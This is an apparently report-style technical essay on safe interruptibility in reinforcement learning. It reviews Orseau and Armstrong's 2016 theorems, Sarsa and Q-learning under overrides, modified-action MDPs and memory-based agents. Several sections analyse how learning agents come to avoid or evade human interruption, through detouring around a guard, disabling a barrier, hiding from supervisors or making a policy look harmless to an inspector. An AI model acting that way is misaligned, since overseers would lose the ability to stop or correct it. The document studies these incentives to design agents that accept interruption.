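# Safe interruptibility when the agent sees only part of the world

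## What did Orseau and Armstrong prove, and what must the agent see for the proof to work?

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Its supervisors will sometimes have to stop it, which usually reduces its reward, so it may learn to avoid the places where stops happen or to disable the stop button. An agent is safely interruptible if a human can repeatedly override it while it learns without causing it to avoid or seek the overrides.

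In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong formally defined safe interruptibility and proved that some standard algorithms have this property. Their opening example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, the more important job, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A robot that treats these shutdowns as part of its task has more reason to stay indoors and sort, which its designers don't want.

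The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, said the aim was that an agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, even after many interruptions. MIRI presented this as one part of corrigibility, a system's broader disposition to help its operators correct or replace it.

The theorems about practical algorithms concern an agent that sees the complete state of a finite world. Most agents outside a simulator see much less, and some of what they do see, such as a lit button or a person walking in, may indicate that an interruption is likely. How much of the 2016 result carries over to these agents depends on which steps of the proofs require the agent to see the full state.

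### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ, which includes a reward rₜ. The history, h, is the sequence of past actions and observations. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each history. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

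In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the state of the environment, and the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), such a state still exists, but the agent sees only observations that depend on it. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where many locations can have the same view of a door but may require different actions. An agent in a POMDP generally does better if it bases its actions on its history or on a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given that history.

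Q-learning and Sarsa, the two main algorithms in the 2016 paper, both keep a table of Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. Q⋆ denotes the true values under the best policy. An agent that knows Q⋆ behaves optimally if it takes the greedy action, the one with the highest value, in each state. A learner also has to try other actions, so it usually follows an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy one otherwise.

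After each step both algorithms move one entry a fraction α of the way towards a learning target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α · target

The Q-learning target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. The Sarsa target is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning is therefore an off-policy algorithm. It learns the values of the best policy even if a different policy, called the behaviour policy, generates the data. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the behaviour policy, including its mistakes. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the difference with a three-state MDP. If the agent never explores, the better of two actions in one state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If it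 takes exploratory actions half the time, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first leads through a state where a random move can lose a lot of reward. An on-policy learner includes that risk in its values. For such a learner, an interruption is another source of actions that its own policy did not choose.

### The interruption scheme

The warehouse robot goes wrong because it treats the rain shutdowns as part of the environment. Orseau and Armstrong therefore temporarily change the agent's behaviour instead of its observations. The record of the agent's experience then looks as if the agent had decided to act differently for a while.

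An interruption, in this sense, is a moment at which an action from a fixed interruption policy replaces the one that the agent's own policy would have chosen. Three things make up an interruption scheme. The initiation function I takes the history and returns a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether an interruption should start. It might return 1 when a detector finds the robot on the verge of a cliff, or when an operator has sent a signal by remote control. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write down the simplest case, in which I is 1 for a pushed button and 0 for a released one. The second component, θₜ, is an upper bound on the probability of interruption at step t. The third is the interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, which may make the robot back away from the cliff or simply halt. Together they turn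 the agent's own policy π, the base policy, into an interruptible one:

INTθ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Suppose the operator has pressed the button (I = 1) and θ = 0.9, where the interruption policy is to halt and the base policy is to drive on. The robot then halts with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. It is odd for a stop button to fail one time in ten, and the reason is in the convergence proofs.

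The product θₜI(h) is the chance that the override takes effect once the button press, or a digitally signed message, has arrived. Orseau and Armstrong warn in their Remark 2 against reading it as the chance that a human presses the button. I and θ are part of the agent, whereas the environment determines the probability of a press. The press reaches the agent as part of an observation, and I then identifies it in the history. The agent's actions can thus change how often people press the button, since a robot that drives towards cliffs will provoke more presses and one that smashes the button will receive none. The formalism does not prevent such actions, so any protection has to come from what the agent learns.

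### The definition

Let Vₜ(π, π′) stand for the expected return from time t onwards if the agent follows π′ after a history that π produced, and let π⋆ be the optimal policy for the environment with no override in force. A base policy π is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θₜ tending to 1 such that

Vₜ(INTθ(π), π⋆) − Vₜ(INTθ(π), π) → 0 with probability 1.

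Less formally, suppose the agent runs under interruptions until time t, when the override is switched off for good. Starting from the same history, the best possible policy would then earn at least as much return as the base policy, and the difference must go to zero as t grows. The weak sense of the definition requires only that the running average of this difference go to zero. Because both policies start from the same history, the agent isn't penalized if earlier interruptions have steered it into a bad position.

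The definition of safe interruptibility does not refer to states. Policies and the environment both take the whole history as input, so the next observation may depend on everything that came before. Orseau and Armstrong say explicitly that they did not restrict the definition to MDPs, and it applies to POMDPs unchanged. In a POMDP, the benchmark π⋆ is the best policy among those that choose actions from the history, so it has no access to the hidden state either. Full observability becomes a requirement later, in the theorems about particular algorithms.

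The definition concerns only the agent's behavior in the limit. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that treats human override as a loss for goal-directed agents, fairly describes the 2016 guarantee as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic", since it does not limit how much an agent avoids interruption in its first million steps. The definition also suits only some kinds of interruption. An agent told it will be switched off at 2 a.m. should put its work in order first, but an agent that acts as though nothing will ever interrupt it has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong mention this case and suspect that it may need a completely different solution.

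It follows immediately that if the base policy is π⋆, the shortfall is zero at every step under any interruption scheme (Theorem 7). Engineers could therefore train an agent without interruptions, wait for it to reach the optimal policy, and then install the override. The hard case is an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### A two-state example

An agent may instead find the policy that earns the most reward with the overrides in force. Orseau and Armstrong call this policy int-optimal and show by example, in their Theorem 8, that it need not be safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

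There are two states, and γ = 0.5. In s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. Interruptions happen in s₂, where the override forces b with probability θ.

With no interruptions the best policy is always to take a, which earns 1 at every step and has the value 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Under interruptions the same policy, starting in s₁, earns 1 at the first step, 1 − θ on average at the second, and at most 1 at each step after that. Its value is therefore no higher than

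1 + 0.5 (1 − θ) + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 2 − θ/2,

which is at most 1.75 when θ is at least 0.5. Always taking b in s₁ earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. (The bound in fact drops below 1.8 as soon as θ passes 0.4.) The int-optimal policy thus stays in s₁, where no override ever touches it. Measured against the definition it falls short by 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step for ever, and an average of 0.2s does not vanish.

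The agent in the example avoids being overridden because it maximises the reward it receives with the overrides in effect. It does not need a concept of a button or a human being to do this.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Theorem 14 states that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, provided that the agent keeps exploring and sees the state. Averaged over chance, each Q-learning update pulls the table Q towards another table, HQ, with entries

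(HQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over the next state s′. (The lemma as printed in the paper lacks the γ, which the update rule has.) If one applies H to two different tables, the largest gap between them shrinks by at least the factor γ. It follows that H leaves exactly one table unchanged, its fixed point, and that table is Q⋆. A standard lemma on noisy iterations then gives convergence to Q⋆ with probability 1, as long as every state-action pair receives infinitely many updates and the step sizes α shrink at a suitable rate. Since ε tends to 0, the base policy becomes greedy with respect to Q⋆. It is then optimal from every state, including any state to which the interruptions have brought the agent, and the shortfall in the definition goes to zero.

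The fixed point does not depend on θ, I or the interruption policy, so it is the same whether people interrupt the agent constantly or never. The table converges to it because the interrupted agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The agent's view of the state matters most for the first fact. An override at s′ changes which action the agent executes there, but the target for the earlier pair (s, a) uses the largest entry at s′ regardless of that action. An override at s changes which entry the algorithm updates, because the algorithm records the reward against the action executed, which is now the forced one. Neither override changes the reward and next state that follow on average from a given action in a given state, because in an MDP these depend only on s and a.

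In the two-state example, Q-learning ends with values in s₁ of 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b. The agent therefore keeps choosing a and entering s₂, where by then the override almost always forces it to take the action that gives no reward.

Sarsa behaves differently because the a′ in its target comes from the behaviour policy, overrides included. The fixed point of interrupted Sarsa satisfies

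Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ θI(s′) · (average of Q(s′, a′) under πᴵᴺᵀ) + (1 − θI(s′)) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ].

θ appears explicitly in this target. We can call any target that includes the rewards lost through later interruptions an interruption-counting target. Orseau and Armstrong show that the Sarsa operator also shrinks differences by the factor γ, up to an error that fades with exploration, so the table converges to the values of the int-optimal policy. In the two-state example, the entry for b in s₁ tends to 1.8 and the entry for a is at most 1.75 once θ reaches 0.5, so the greedy base policy learns to avoid a. This completes the proof that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense (Theorem 15).

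This is consistent with the proof by Singh and colleagues that ordinary Sarsa converges to the optimal policy, because their proof relies on exploration that fades away. As ε tends to 0, random actions stop lowering Sarsa's target, but interruptions continue to lower it because θ tends to 1.

Safe Sarsa fixes this with a one-line change. It draws the a′ in the target from the base policy, even when the override makes the agent execute a different action. The operator is then the same as for Sarsa without interruptions, so the fixed point no longer depends on θ, and Theorem 17 gives strong safe interruptibility under the same conditions as for Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm can be repaired this simply. They said this was unclear for policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of reading it off a table of values.

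### Why the button must sometimes fail

The second fact, unending exploration, is why θ must stay below 1 at every finite time. If a pressed button always forced a halt in some state, the agent would never learn what its other actions do there.

Singh and colleagues showed that, without interruptions, an agent explores enough if it sets ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1. Each of the m actions then has a probability of at least c/(m·n(s)) at each visit. Because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a theorem on infinite sequences of random events, implies that the agent takes every action infinitely often. With interruptions, the agent carries out an exploratory action only if the override does not fire. In a state with I = 1, the probability of each exploratory action falls to ε(1 − θ)/m. If ε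 and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n². The series of 1/n² terms has a finite sum, so the agent might explore an action only finitely many times.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore divide the allowance between the two. Their first schedule is

ε = c/√n(s) and θ = 1 − c′/√n(s),

with c and c′ above 0 and at most 1, so that the product shrinks like 1/n again. Their second schedule depends on time alone: ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. It works in every finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, because even high powers of 1/log t have an infinite sum.

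Both schedules satisfy the theorem, but both raise θ slowly. Under the first, with c = c′ = 1 and four actions, θ reaches 0.99 after 10,000 visits to a state where the button is always down. By then, the agent has tried an action that neither the interruption policy nor the greedy rule would pick about two and a half times on average. Under the second schedule with c′ = 1, θ reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps and 0.99 only after e¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 44 digits. A smaller c′ brings θ close to 1 sooner but makes exploration even rarer. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether θ can grow faster without loss of convergence.

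### What the agent has to see

For Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, the paper assumes bounded rewards and a finite, communicating MDP, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. For each state-action pair, the step sizes α must add up to infinity so that the learned values can move any distance from where they started. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that the noise averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

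The proof also assumes that the values are stored in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, which excludes the neural networks that most current systems use. Murphy describes how estimates can grow without limit when an algorithm combines function approximation, targets made from its own estimates, and off-policy data. Q-learning with a neural network has all three features. Off-policy learning, which protects tabular Q-learning from the effects of interruptions, can therefore contribute to instability when a neural network replaces the table.

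The proof also assumes an MDP, which means that the agent's observation is the state. The agent does not have to see I, θ or the interruption policy, and Q-learning does not need a record of whether an override took place. It needs the executed action, the reward and the next state. But what it treats as the state must, together with the action, fix the probabilities of the reward and the next state. If I depends on a button, then in the simplest version the button's position is part of the state, and the chance that the human presses it at the next step can depend only on the current state and action.

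*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), a paper on goals that leave an agent willing to accept changes, describes the 2016 approach as limited to state spaces that contain neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. This reads the definitions too strictly, since by Remark 2 the signal arrives in the agent's observations, and I takes it from those observations. The objection holds for a shutdown that works by something other than replacing actions. If a shutdown removed the agent from the world or rewrote its goal, the loss would be part of the environment's dynamics, Q⋆ would include it, and a Q-learner would have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

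In the MDP theorems, Orseau and Armstrong let I and the interruption policy depend only on the current state. They note in footnote 3 that this is mostly for convenience. I can depend on the past without breaking the Markov assumption, because it affects the policy and not the environment. For example, a rule might halt a robot on its third visit to a cliff edge but not on its first two. The robot's behaviour at the edge then depends on its past, but each action there has the same effect on every visit, so the target of Q-learning does not change. The exploration bound also still holds, since it requires only that I never exceeds 1. The simplification matters more for Sarsa, because I(s′) appears in the fixed-point equation itself.

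In a POMDP, the environment can make the probabilities of the reward and the next observation depend on the past, even when the current observation and action are fixed. The footnote does not cover this kind of dependence.

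## Does a visible button give a learning agent a reason to avoid it?

Seeing the button does not by itself give an agent a reason to avoid it. An agent learns to avoid the button only if it has information that helps it predict interruptions and a learning target that counts them as losses. In a fully observed world, every agent has that information, so any difference in how two agents treat the button must come from their learning targets.

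### A robot at a checkpoint

The following calculation is original to this report. A delivery robot stands at a fork. The long route gives a reward of 0.8. The short route gives a reward of 1 but passes a checkpoint, where a guard holds down a stop button whenever the robot arrives. θ is fixed at 0.9, so the override replaces "drive on" with "halt" nine times out of ten, and a halted robot gets a reward of 0. Each run ends at the checkpoint or at the destination, and rewards are not discounted.

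One-step Q-learning learns a value of 1 for driving on at the checkpoint, because driving on gives a reward of 1 whenever it happens, and a value of 0 for halting. Its target for the short route uses the larger value, so the short route is worth 1 and the robot takes it. The Sarsa robot sees the same button, but Sarsa uses the value of the action that the robot executes at the checkpoint. Its value for the short route is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the robot takes the long route.

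Now suppose that the guard is on duty in only half the runs, and a sign at the fork shows whether he is there. Q-learning values the short route at 1 whatever the sign shows. Sarsa values it at 0.1 when the guard is on duty and at 1 when he is not, so it takes the long route only when he is on duty. If someone removes the sign, the robot finds out about the guard only on arrival, and Sarsa's value for the short route becomes the average, 0.55. This is still below the long route's value of 0.8, so the robot takes the long route every time. Removing the sign therefore makes the avoidance less selective. It would end the avoidance only if the guard were on duty in fewer than about 22% of runs, because the average would then be above 0.8.

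### Four objectives that come apart

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) develops a general theory of such cases. Its modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP with an added function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that an agent with policy π executes action a in state s. Without any override, this probability is π(a | s). In Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme, it is given by the interruptible policy INTθ(π), with θ fixed.

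P_A may depend on the whole policy, including what it would do in other states. The model therefore also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's activations before letting it act, and accidental changes such as a damaged motor. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy, which correspond to the base policy and the behaviour policy, respectively.

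Reinforcement learning algorithms pursue several different objectives, which all lead to optimal policies in an ordinary MDP. In a MAMDP they can lead to different ones. Reward maximisation looks for the policy that collects the highest return with the override in force:

π = arg max E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where each action comes from P_A(· | π, s).

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that score well, without using information about states or transitions. The override changes the scores, so the solution depends on P_A.

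Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)], with π(s) = arg maxₐ Q(s, a).

P_A does not appear in these equations, so their solution in a MAMDP is the optimal policy of the underlying MDP, in which nobody overrides the agent's actions (Proposition 2). This extends the 2016 result for Q-learning to overrides that depend on the policy.

Sarsa belongs to a family of algorithms that estimate the value of the agent's current policy while making that policy greedy with respect to the estimates. Once overrides exist, the next action a′ in such an estimate can come from either of two distributions. The virtual policy value objective takes it from the agent's own policy:

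Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ from π(· | s′).

The empirical policy value objective takes it from what the agent actually executes:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ from P_A(· | π, s′).

In both cases π must also be greedy with respect to Q. The optimal policy of the underlying MDP is again the solution to the virtual objective (Proposition 3), whereas the empirical objective depends on P_A. Safe Sarsa pursues the virtual objective and ordinary Sarsa the empirical one, so Langlois and Everitt call them Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa.

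One convergence theorem covers Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa. All three move a Q-table entry towards R + γQ(S′, A′) and differ only in the rule that picks A′. If the rule has a fixed point, the table converges to that point under the same conditions on exploration and step sizes as in the 2016 theorems.

The empirical objective may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a state with three actions, where action 1 has value 2 and action 2 has value −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, with γ = 0.9. The override replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1. At any lower probability, action 3 is worth more than 2, so a greedy policy must always choose it. But once the policy does, the override applies and the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, below that of action 1, so no policy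 is greedy with respect to its own values. This problem requires an override that depends on the policy. In the 2016 scheme, I and θ do not depend on the base policy, and Sarsa has a fixed point for each value of θ.

### Two ways to evade an override

An agent whose objective depends on P_A can respond in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer or interfere less with its objective, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling the off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy to avoid an override in the current state, for instance by choosing actions that do not trigger one or by making its neural network look harmless to an overseer who inspects it. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

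They define both incentives with influence diagrams, which are graphs of how the variables in a decision problem affect one another. A learner has a reason to respond to P_A only if P_A influences the same reward along two paths, one through the learned policy and one that bypasses it. The diagram allows an adversarial policy incentive if the paths meet before the path through the policy has reached a state, and an adversarial state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

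A small addition to the checkpoint example shows the difference. Suppose the robot can also creep past the guard for a reward of 0.9, and the guard presses the button only if the robot tries to drive on at full speed.

| Objective | State incentive | Policy incentive | Robot's choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | yes | yes | short route, creeps | 0.9 |
| Bellman optimality | no | no | short route, drives on | 0.1 |
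| Virtual policy value | no | no | short route, drives on | 0.1 |
| Empirical policy value | yes | no | long route | 0.8 |

At the checkpoint, Sarsa's table holds 1 for driving on and 0.9 for creeping, because each entry records what follows when the robot actually executes that action. The greedy policy would therefore choose to drive on, and the guard would stop the robot. But at the fork, the target for the short route includes that stop, so the robot takes the long route. Sarsa accounts for later overrides but values the current action as if it could not be overridden.

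The table also shows that indifference lowers reward. The two objectives that don't account for the guard yield 0.1 per run, an eighth of what the long route would have yielded.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that safe interruptibility changes only what happens after an interruption, so it does not help with an agent that foresees one before anyone has stopped it. Here too, whether foresight leads to avoidance depends on the agent's objective. An agent that plans with a model of the world that includes P_A, and maximises the reward it predicts, could take the long route on its first run. An agent that knows the same about the guard but plans for Bellman optimality would take the short route, because it assumes it will execute whatever action it chooses. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a way for designers to intentionally blind agents to certain properties of their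 environment. Yudkowsky also argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to want it to remain. The MAMDP theory does not address this argument, because it takes the learning algorithm as given.

### Why on-policy and off-policy are the wrong categories

Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict what it learns when it can be interrupted. The 2016 theorems suggest that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy algorithms avoid them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa this way. But virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning, even though it is on-policy, since it draws the next action in its target from the agent's current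 policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they respond to overrides differently from each other. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the trained agents behaved as the theory predicts.

Policy-gradient methods are harder to classify. They raise the probability of actions that are followed by a high return, and this return includes any losses from interruptions. At the fork, such a method would shift the robot towards the long route. At the checkpoint, the executed action may not come from the policy that the method is adjusting, so the update may not move that policy towards higher reward. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and leave a precise description to future work.

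The rule also fails for off-policy algorithms. One-step Q-learning computes its target from one observed reward and the largest table entry at the next state. Many practical versions use a multi-step target, which adds up n observed rewards and the largest table entry at the state reached after them, so that information about distant rewards reaches earlier states faster. But the observed rewards come from the behaviour policy, so an interruption within those n steps affects the target. In the checkpoint example, a two-step target for the short route includes the full effect of the stop and equals 0.1, the same value as for Sarsa. Leike and colleagues switched off multi-step targets in Rainbow, an extended form of Q-learning with a neural network, to avoid "partial on-policy behavior".

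Peng's Q(λ), an algorithm from the 1990s, averages the targets for all n and gives the n-step target the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0 it is one-step Q-learning, and with λ = 1 it uses only observed rewards. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, proved where it ends up if a fixed behaviour policy μ generates the data. It converges to the values of the best policy of the form

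λμ + (1 − λ)π,

that is, a policy that follows μ with probability λ at each step and is otherwise free to choose. If μ contains interruptions, so does this mixture.

At the original checkpoint, where the robot can't creep, μ drives on with probability 0.1. The mixture drives on with probability 0.1λ + (1 − λ), so Peng's Q(λ) gives the short route a value of 1 − 0.9λ. This value falls steadily from Q-learning's towards Sarsa's as λ increases, but the robot's behaviour changes suddenly. Once λ exceeds 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, the value is below 0.8 and the robot avoids the checkpoint.

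The effect compounds when the route has several interruptions. With two such checkpoints in a row, the short route is worth (1 − 0.9λ)², and the robot starts to avoid it at a λ of about 0.12. An older conjecture was that the algorithm would converge to a hybrid of the values of μ and the optimal values. At λ = 0.5, a simple average of the two would be 0.505, but the mixture policy is worth only about 0.30.

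Engineers have a reason to accept this distortion, since a larger λ gives a faster guaranteed rate of convergence. Kozuno and colleagues show that each full update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). For γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.99 at λ = 0 and about 0.91 at λ = 0.9, so the error falls by at least about 9% per update instead of 1%. They also prove that Peng's Q(λ) reaches the optimal policy if the behaviour policy gradually follows the greedy one, as it often does in practice. Interruptions break this condition because, as θ tends to 1, the behaviour policy at the checkpoint moves closer to halting, however much the greedy policy favours driving on.

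Other multi-step algorithms avoid the problem by cutting off the observed rewards where the behaviour departs from the policy they are learning about. Watkins's Q(λ) does this at any action that is not greedy, so it would exclude a forced halt at the checkpoint, and the short route would keep its value of 1. The later Retrace algorithm makes a similar correction with probabilities. Both converge to the optimal values under suitable conditions without requiring the behaviour policy to become greedy. In the continuous-control experiments of Kozuno and colleagues, however, Retrace generally did significantly worse than Peng's Q(λ). A developer who chooses by benchmark scores might therefore pick Peng's Q(λ), which lets interruptions affect the learned values.

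### Overriding the action or changing the environment

So far the guard's button has replaced one action with another. Suppose he lowers a barrier instead. The robot executes "drive on", and with probability 0.9 the barrier holds it in place for a reward of 0. Driving on is now worth only 0.1 in the environment itself. Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and Peng's Q(λ) at any λ all value the short route at 0.1 and take the long one. If the robot could disable the barrier by giving up less than 0.2 in reward, each algorithm would learn to do so, since the short route would still yield more reward than the long one.

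An override can produce the same training data as a barrier if it forces a halt but the software records the action the robot proposed. "Drive on" then seems to earn nothing in nine cases out of ten, and Q-learning learns to avoid the button. Leike and colleagues had this problem in their off-switch test, where Rainbow ignored interruptions only after they changed the code so that it learned from the action actually taken instead of the one proposed.

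Much work on safe reinforcement learning deliberately treats overrides as part of the environment. A safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is dangerous. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a filtered MDP, in which the transitions and rewards for a proposed action are those of the action that the filter φ lets through:

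P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

They prove that if the filter intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe, the optimal policy of the filtered MDP, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy. The learner doesn't need to know about the filter, but the values it learns include every effect of the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains high-dimensional systems behind such a filter and likewise updates the policy on the proposed actions and the filtered returns, so the policy adapts to interventions.

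This makes sense for an automatic filter that blocks only dangerous actions. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which a policy unaware of its filter kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering overrides. The same training method is a poor choice when a human uses the override to correct the agent, because the agent then learns to avoid the human. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found in their benchmarks that adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training further. At the checkpoint, a penalty p applied to the proposed action would lower the value of driving on from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.9p and strengthen the agent's reason to avoid the guard.

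Ignoring all changes to an agent's actions can also cause problems. In another environment by Leike and colleagues, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which it acts at random most of the time. A Q-learning agent drinks it because its target is calculated as if the agent will follow the best policy afterwards, while a Sarsa agent learns to walk around it. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent can learn to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky if the designer treats the interruption as a modified action and the drunkenness as part of the environment. This works only for changes that depend on the action proposed in the current state. A supervisor's response to the whole policy, such as a decision based on what the agent would do in other states, cannot be represented in the transition probabilities of an MDP.

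## What can an agent with memory do with early warning signs?

An agent with memory can act on a warning sign long after the sign is out of view. In the checkpoint example, the sign that showed whether the guard was on duty stood at the fork, where the robot had to choose its route. A real robot may pass a lit doorway or hear someone arrive well before its route divides. If it acts only on its current observation, it no longer has that information when it reaches the fork.

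### How a policy carries a cue forward

The policies in Orseau and Armstrong's definition take the whole history as input, so they can respond to anything the agent has ever seen. A practical agent can't store a separate value for every history, since ten possible observations give ten billion sequences of length ten. One shortcut is to use only a fixed number of recent observations. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games in 2015, took the last four screens as input. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) pointed out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that DQN could not master a game that required remembering more than four screens.

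A recurrent network instead keeps a set of numbers, m, and updates them at every step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, call this the default choice for tasks that require an agent to combine information over time. In this report's notation, such a policy has the form

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, oₜ), with aₜ drawn from π(· | oₜ, mₜ).

People usually call m the network's hidden state, but it is part of the agent, unlike the hidden state of a POMDP. In the simplest case, m is a single number that starts at 0. Suppose f sets m to 1 when a light is on and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the agent sees the light on, m will still be 1 at a fork ten steps later, so π can choose a different route depending on whether the light was on. Training has to find both the weights that record the light in m and the weights that use m to choose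 the route.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) distinguishes memory length, which is how far back the agent must remember, from credit assignment length, which is how long an action takes to affect the reward. In a long T-maze, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and must turn the correct way at the far end. The memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is 1 because only the last action matters. For a robot that might detour around a guard, the memory length runs from the light to the fork, and the credit assignment length runs from the fork to the stop.

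### How training links the light to the detour

The calculations in this section are original to this report. Suppose the robot passes a doorway ten steps before the fork. The guard is on duty in half the runs, and a light at the doorway is on whenever he is on duty. As before, the long route gives 0.8, and the short route gives 1 when the guard is off duty and an average of 0.1 when he is on duty.

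A basic policy-gradient method changes the network's weights after each action in proportion to

(G − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ, mₜ),

where G is the return that followed the action, b is a baseline such as the average return, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. Suppose an untrained robot takes each route half the time, so that its average return is 0.675. The short route then earns 0.575 less than this with the guard and 0.325 more without him. If m is the same in both cases, these effects average out to −0.125, and training shifts the robot towards the long route in every run. If m differs, training makes the short route less likely after a lit doorway and more likely after a dark one.

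The update also changes f. Since m at the fork depends on every earlier value of m, backpropagation through time can carry a learning signal from the return back to the step where the light was visible and adjust how the network stored the light. This signal usually weakens on the way. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.5% is left after fifty steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and gated recurrent units use learned gates that can keep the factor close to 1.

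*Policy Gradient Algorithms with Monte Carlo Tree Learning for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) trained an LSTM policy on a T-maze and reported that the original version was not very difficult. The task is harder when the gap between the early observation and the decision is much longer. *Memo* (2025) tested memory on a T-maze of 10,000 steps and found, across several benchmarks, that recurrent summaries typically needed far more training than transformers. A transformer's attention links a late decision directly to an early observation, so the training signal does not have to pass through every step in between.

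The robot could also settle on the long route before it learns to use the light. Once it takes that route almost every time, it collects little evidence that the short route is safe after a dark doorway.

Recurrent Q-learning needs the same kind of memory, but how it uses the light depends on its target. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and showed it one screen at a time. In their version of Pong, each screen was blank with probability 0.5, and no single screen revealed the ball's velocity. The network still played well, and some of its units responded to events such as a missed ball. They trained it with the one-step Q-learning target, so a robot trained this way would value the short route at 1 whether or not it remembered the light.

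Hausknecht and Stone's updates each covered ten steps and started with an empty memory, which made longer dependencies harder to learn. R2D2, which Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues presented in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), stores the network's recurrent state with each sequence of experience. *Acme* (2020), which describes a DeepMind research framework, explains that these stored states become outdated as the network's weights change. R2D2 therefore first runs the network over a "burn-in" stretch, which refreshes the recurrent state without updating the weights.

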